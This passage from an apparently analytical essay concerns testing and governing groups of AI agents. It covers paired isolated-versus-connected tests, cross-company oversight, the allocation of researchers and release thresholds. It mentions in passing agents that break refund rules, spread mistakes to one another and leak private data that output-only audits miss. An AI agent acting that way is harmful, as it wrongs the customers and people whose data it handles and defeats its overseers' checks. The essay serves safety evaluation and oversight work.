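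The developer should report the failure rate for connected groups as well as the difference between connected and isolated groups. If isolated groups failed 60% of the time and connected groups 55%, interaction would have slightly reduced failures, but the system would still fail too often to be used. The developer should also report how many agents broke the rule, because contact can spread one agent's mistake to the others without changing whether the group failed.

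The developer would need to keep the agents' messages as well as their final outputs. In AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy in groups of agents, audits that checked only the outputs missed 41.7% of the violations. A realistic refund system matters too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that more realistic benchmarks have consistently found more unsafe behaviour than simpler ones testing similar risks. Using the same simple system in both conditions might not cancel that bias, since agents could behave differently towards one another when the stakes seem real.

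This example takes 4,000 agent shifts. Half are isolated runs, which also serve as a large single-system test. For a developer that would have run those anyway, testing the interaction roughly doubles the bill, but the added cost is much less than that of setting up a second safety programme from nothing.

### One governing body or several

The refund test is simple to organise because one company controls all 20 agents. The Australian government's August 2026 report on multi-agent risks and controls distinguishes agents under one governing body from agents under several, and that difference would affect nearly every part of equal treatment.

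A company that governs the whole group can run both conditions of the test, read every message and switch the group off. It can also make one person responsible for the group as well as for each agent. Otherwise, the team that owns the refund agent and the team that owns the message board can each truthfully report that their part works. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a setting like this. All the agents were OpenAI's, so the company could have put someone in charge of what they did together without a new law or treaty.

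When different organizations govern the agents, no single organization can monitor and control the whole interaction. If a retailer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, each company sees its own half of the exchange and can switch off only its own agent. Neither may want to show the other its agent's instructions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo with the Brookings Institution argues that current governance frameworks can't handle system-level risks, and its argument is most persuasive for cases like this.

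An independent tester could test each company's agent alone and then with the others, and tell each company only what it needed to know. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Six agents from different companies can form 15 pairs and 57 groups of two or more. The tester would have to start with the combinations that are most common in use, or where a failure would do the most harm, and would miss some.

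Someone also has to be responsible when a combination of agents fails. The Delphi experts assigned most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They were less sure about infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, networks and data. One expert thought these companies should carry a lot of responsibility for multi-agent risks, because agents' messages pass through their services and they could require agents to prove their identity. Saeri and colleagues think this disagreement is mainly about values. Legislators or courts will have to decide whether to blame the company closest to the harm or the one best placed to prevent it, because more data won't settle the question.

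Identity checks, for example, need several institutions. A company can give its own agents reliable identities, but those identities are of little use in a market unless other companies can check them. Incident records also need cooperation. After a failure between two companies' agents, an investigator needs the right to see both companies' logs, and the logs need synchronized timestamps.

### Who should get the next researcher

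Even people who accept all this may object that researchers are scarce, and that moving any of them away from single-system safety could do harm.

The Delphi study can't settle that objection, because it ranks risks by how dangerous they seem. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk or what that would cost. The deciding factor is how much one more researcher would achieve, as in the earlier comparison of alignment and coordination.

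Suppose that single-system failures threaten 1,000 units of harm and have 500 researchers working on them, and that coordination failures threaten 200 units and have 50. The earliest researchers in a field can take the easiest problems, so let the value of the next one be

value of the next researcher = *t* × (harm threatened) / (researchers already at work)

where *t* is how tractable the problem is. If *t* is 1 for both, the next researcher is worth 1,000/500 = 2 in single-system safety and 200/50 = 4 in coordination. Coordination should get the next researcher, although it is only a fifth as large a problem.

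That advantage disappears under other plausible assumptions:

| Assumption | Single-system safety | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 4 |
| Coordination is only a third as tractable | 2 | 1.3 |
| Better single models will remove three-quarters of the coordination harm anyway | 2 | 1 |
| 200 people already work on coordination | 2 | 1 |

Even the favourable case doesn't support an equal division. The value of an additional researcher in the smaller field falls as the field grows, dropping to 2 when it has 100 researchers. If the 550 existing researchers could move freely, the best division would be about 458 on single-system safety and 92 on coordination. That would nearly double the number working on coordination but still leave it with only a sixth of the total.

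The formula probably overstates what very small fields can achieve. The first few researchers may achieve almost nothing if they can't afford to run hundreds of agents. In that case, funding one well-equipped team would be better than spreading the same number of people across several laboratories.

Nobody has measured the real values, and a single figure for each field would hide differences between kinds of work. Someone who wants to write a new benchmark might do more good by working on robustness, which has no benchmark of its own, than by adding to the nine for groups of agents. Inside the companies that build the models, work on coordination seems more useful, because testers already run single agents and could repeat some of those tests with agents connected to each other. The strongest case for moving resources towards coordination is therefore limited to more testing by developers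 before release.

A developer could also find out how valuable this work is by trying it. If paired tests on, say, ten common tasks found no interaction effect larger than a few points, the developer could reasonably put the next tester back on single systems. If two or three tasks showed effects like the one in the refund example, it should extend the tests.

### Equal standing without equal budgets

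Coordination risk could count as much as single-system safety in decisions about releasing a model, even if it gets less of the testing budget. A developer might spend 5% of that budget on groups of agents and still treat a bad result as seriously as a bad result for a single agent. Similarly, a building inspector may spend ten hours on a theatre's structure and one on its fire exits, but can refuse to let it open because of either.

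The developer might set the limits in advance at a 10% failure rate for connected groups and an interaction effect of 5 points. The refund agents would exceed both. Someone who doesn't answer to the product's sales team would need the power to enforce the limits.

Equal budgets would achieve much less without that authority. A developer could spend half its safety budget on groups of agents, publish excellent research and still release the refund agents.

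One objection is that every extra test that can stop a release adds another chance of stopping it by mistake. Suppose a tester examines all 57 possible groups of two or more agents from a set of six, and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating any test that raised an alarm, and stopping the release only if the alarm recurred, would cut the chance of a mistaken stop to about 13%. Only about three of the 57 tests would normally need repeating, so this would add little work.

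The limits will also be somewhat arbitrary at first. Nobody yet knows what interaction effect is normal for a group of 20 agents, so a developer that picked a limit of 5 points today would be guessing. It could publish results for a few releases before using the test to block any, as long as it set the date for that change in advance. It should still act immediately on a result as bad as a 30% failure rate. Single-system tests need similar care. When four of them rank the same 12 models in almost unrelated orders, passing any one of them is weak evidence that a model is safe.
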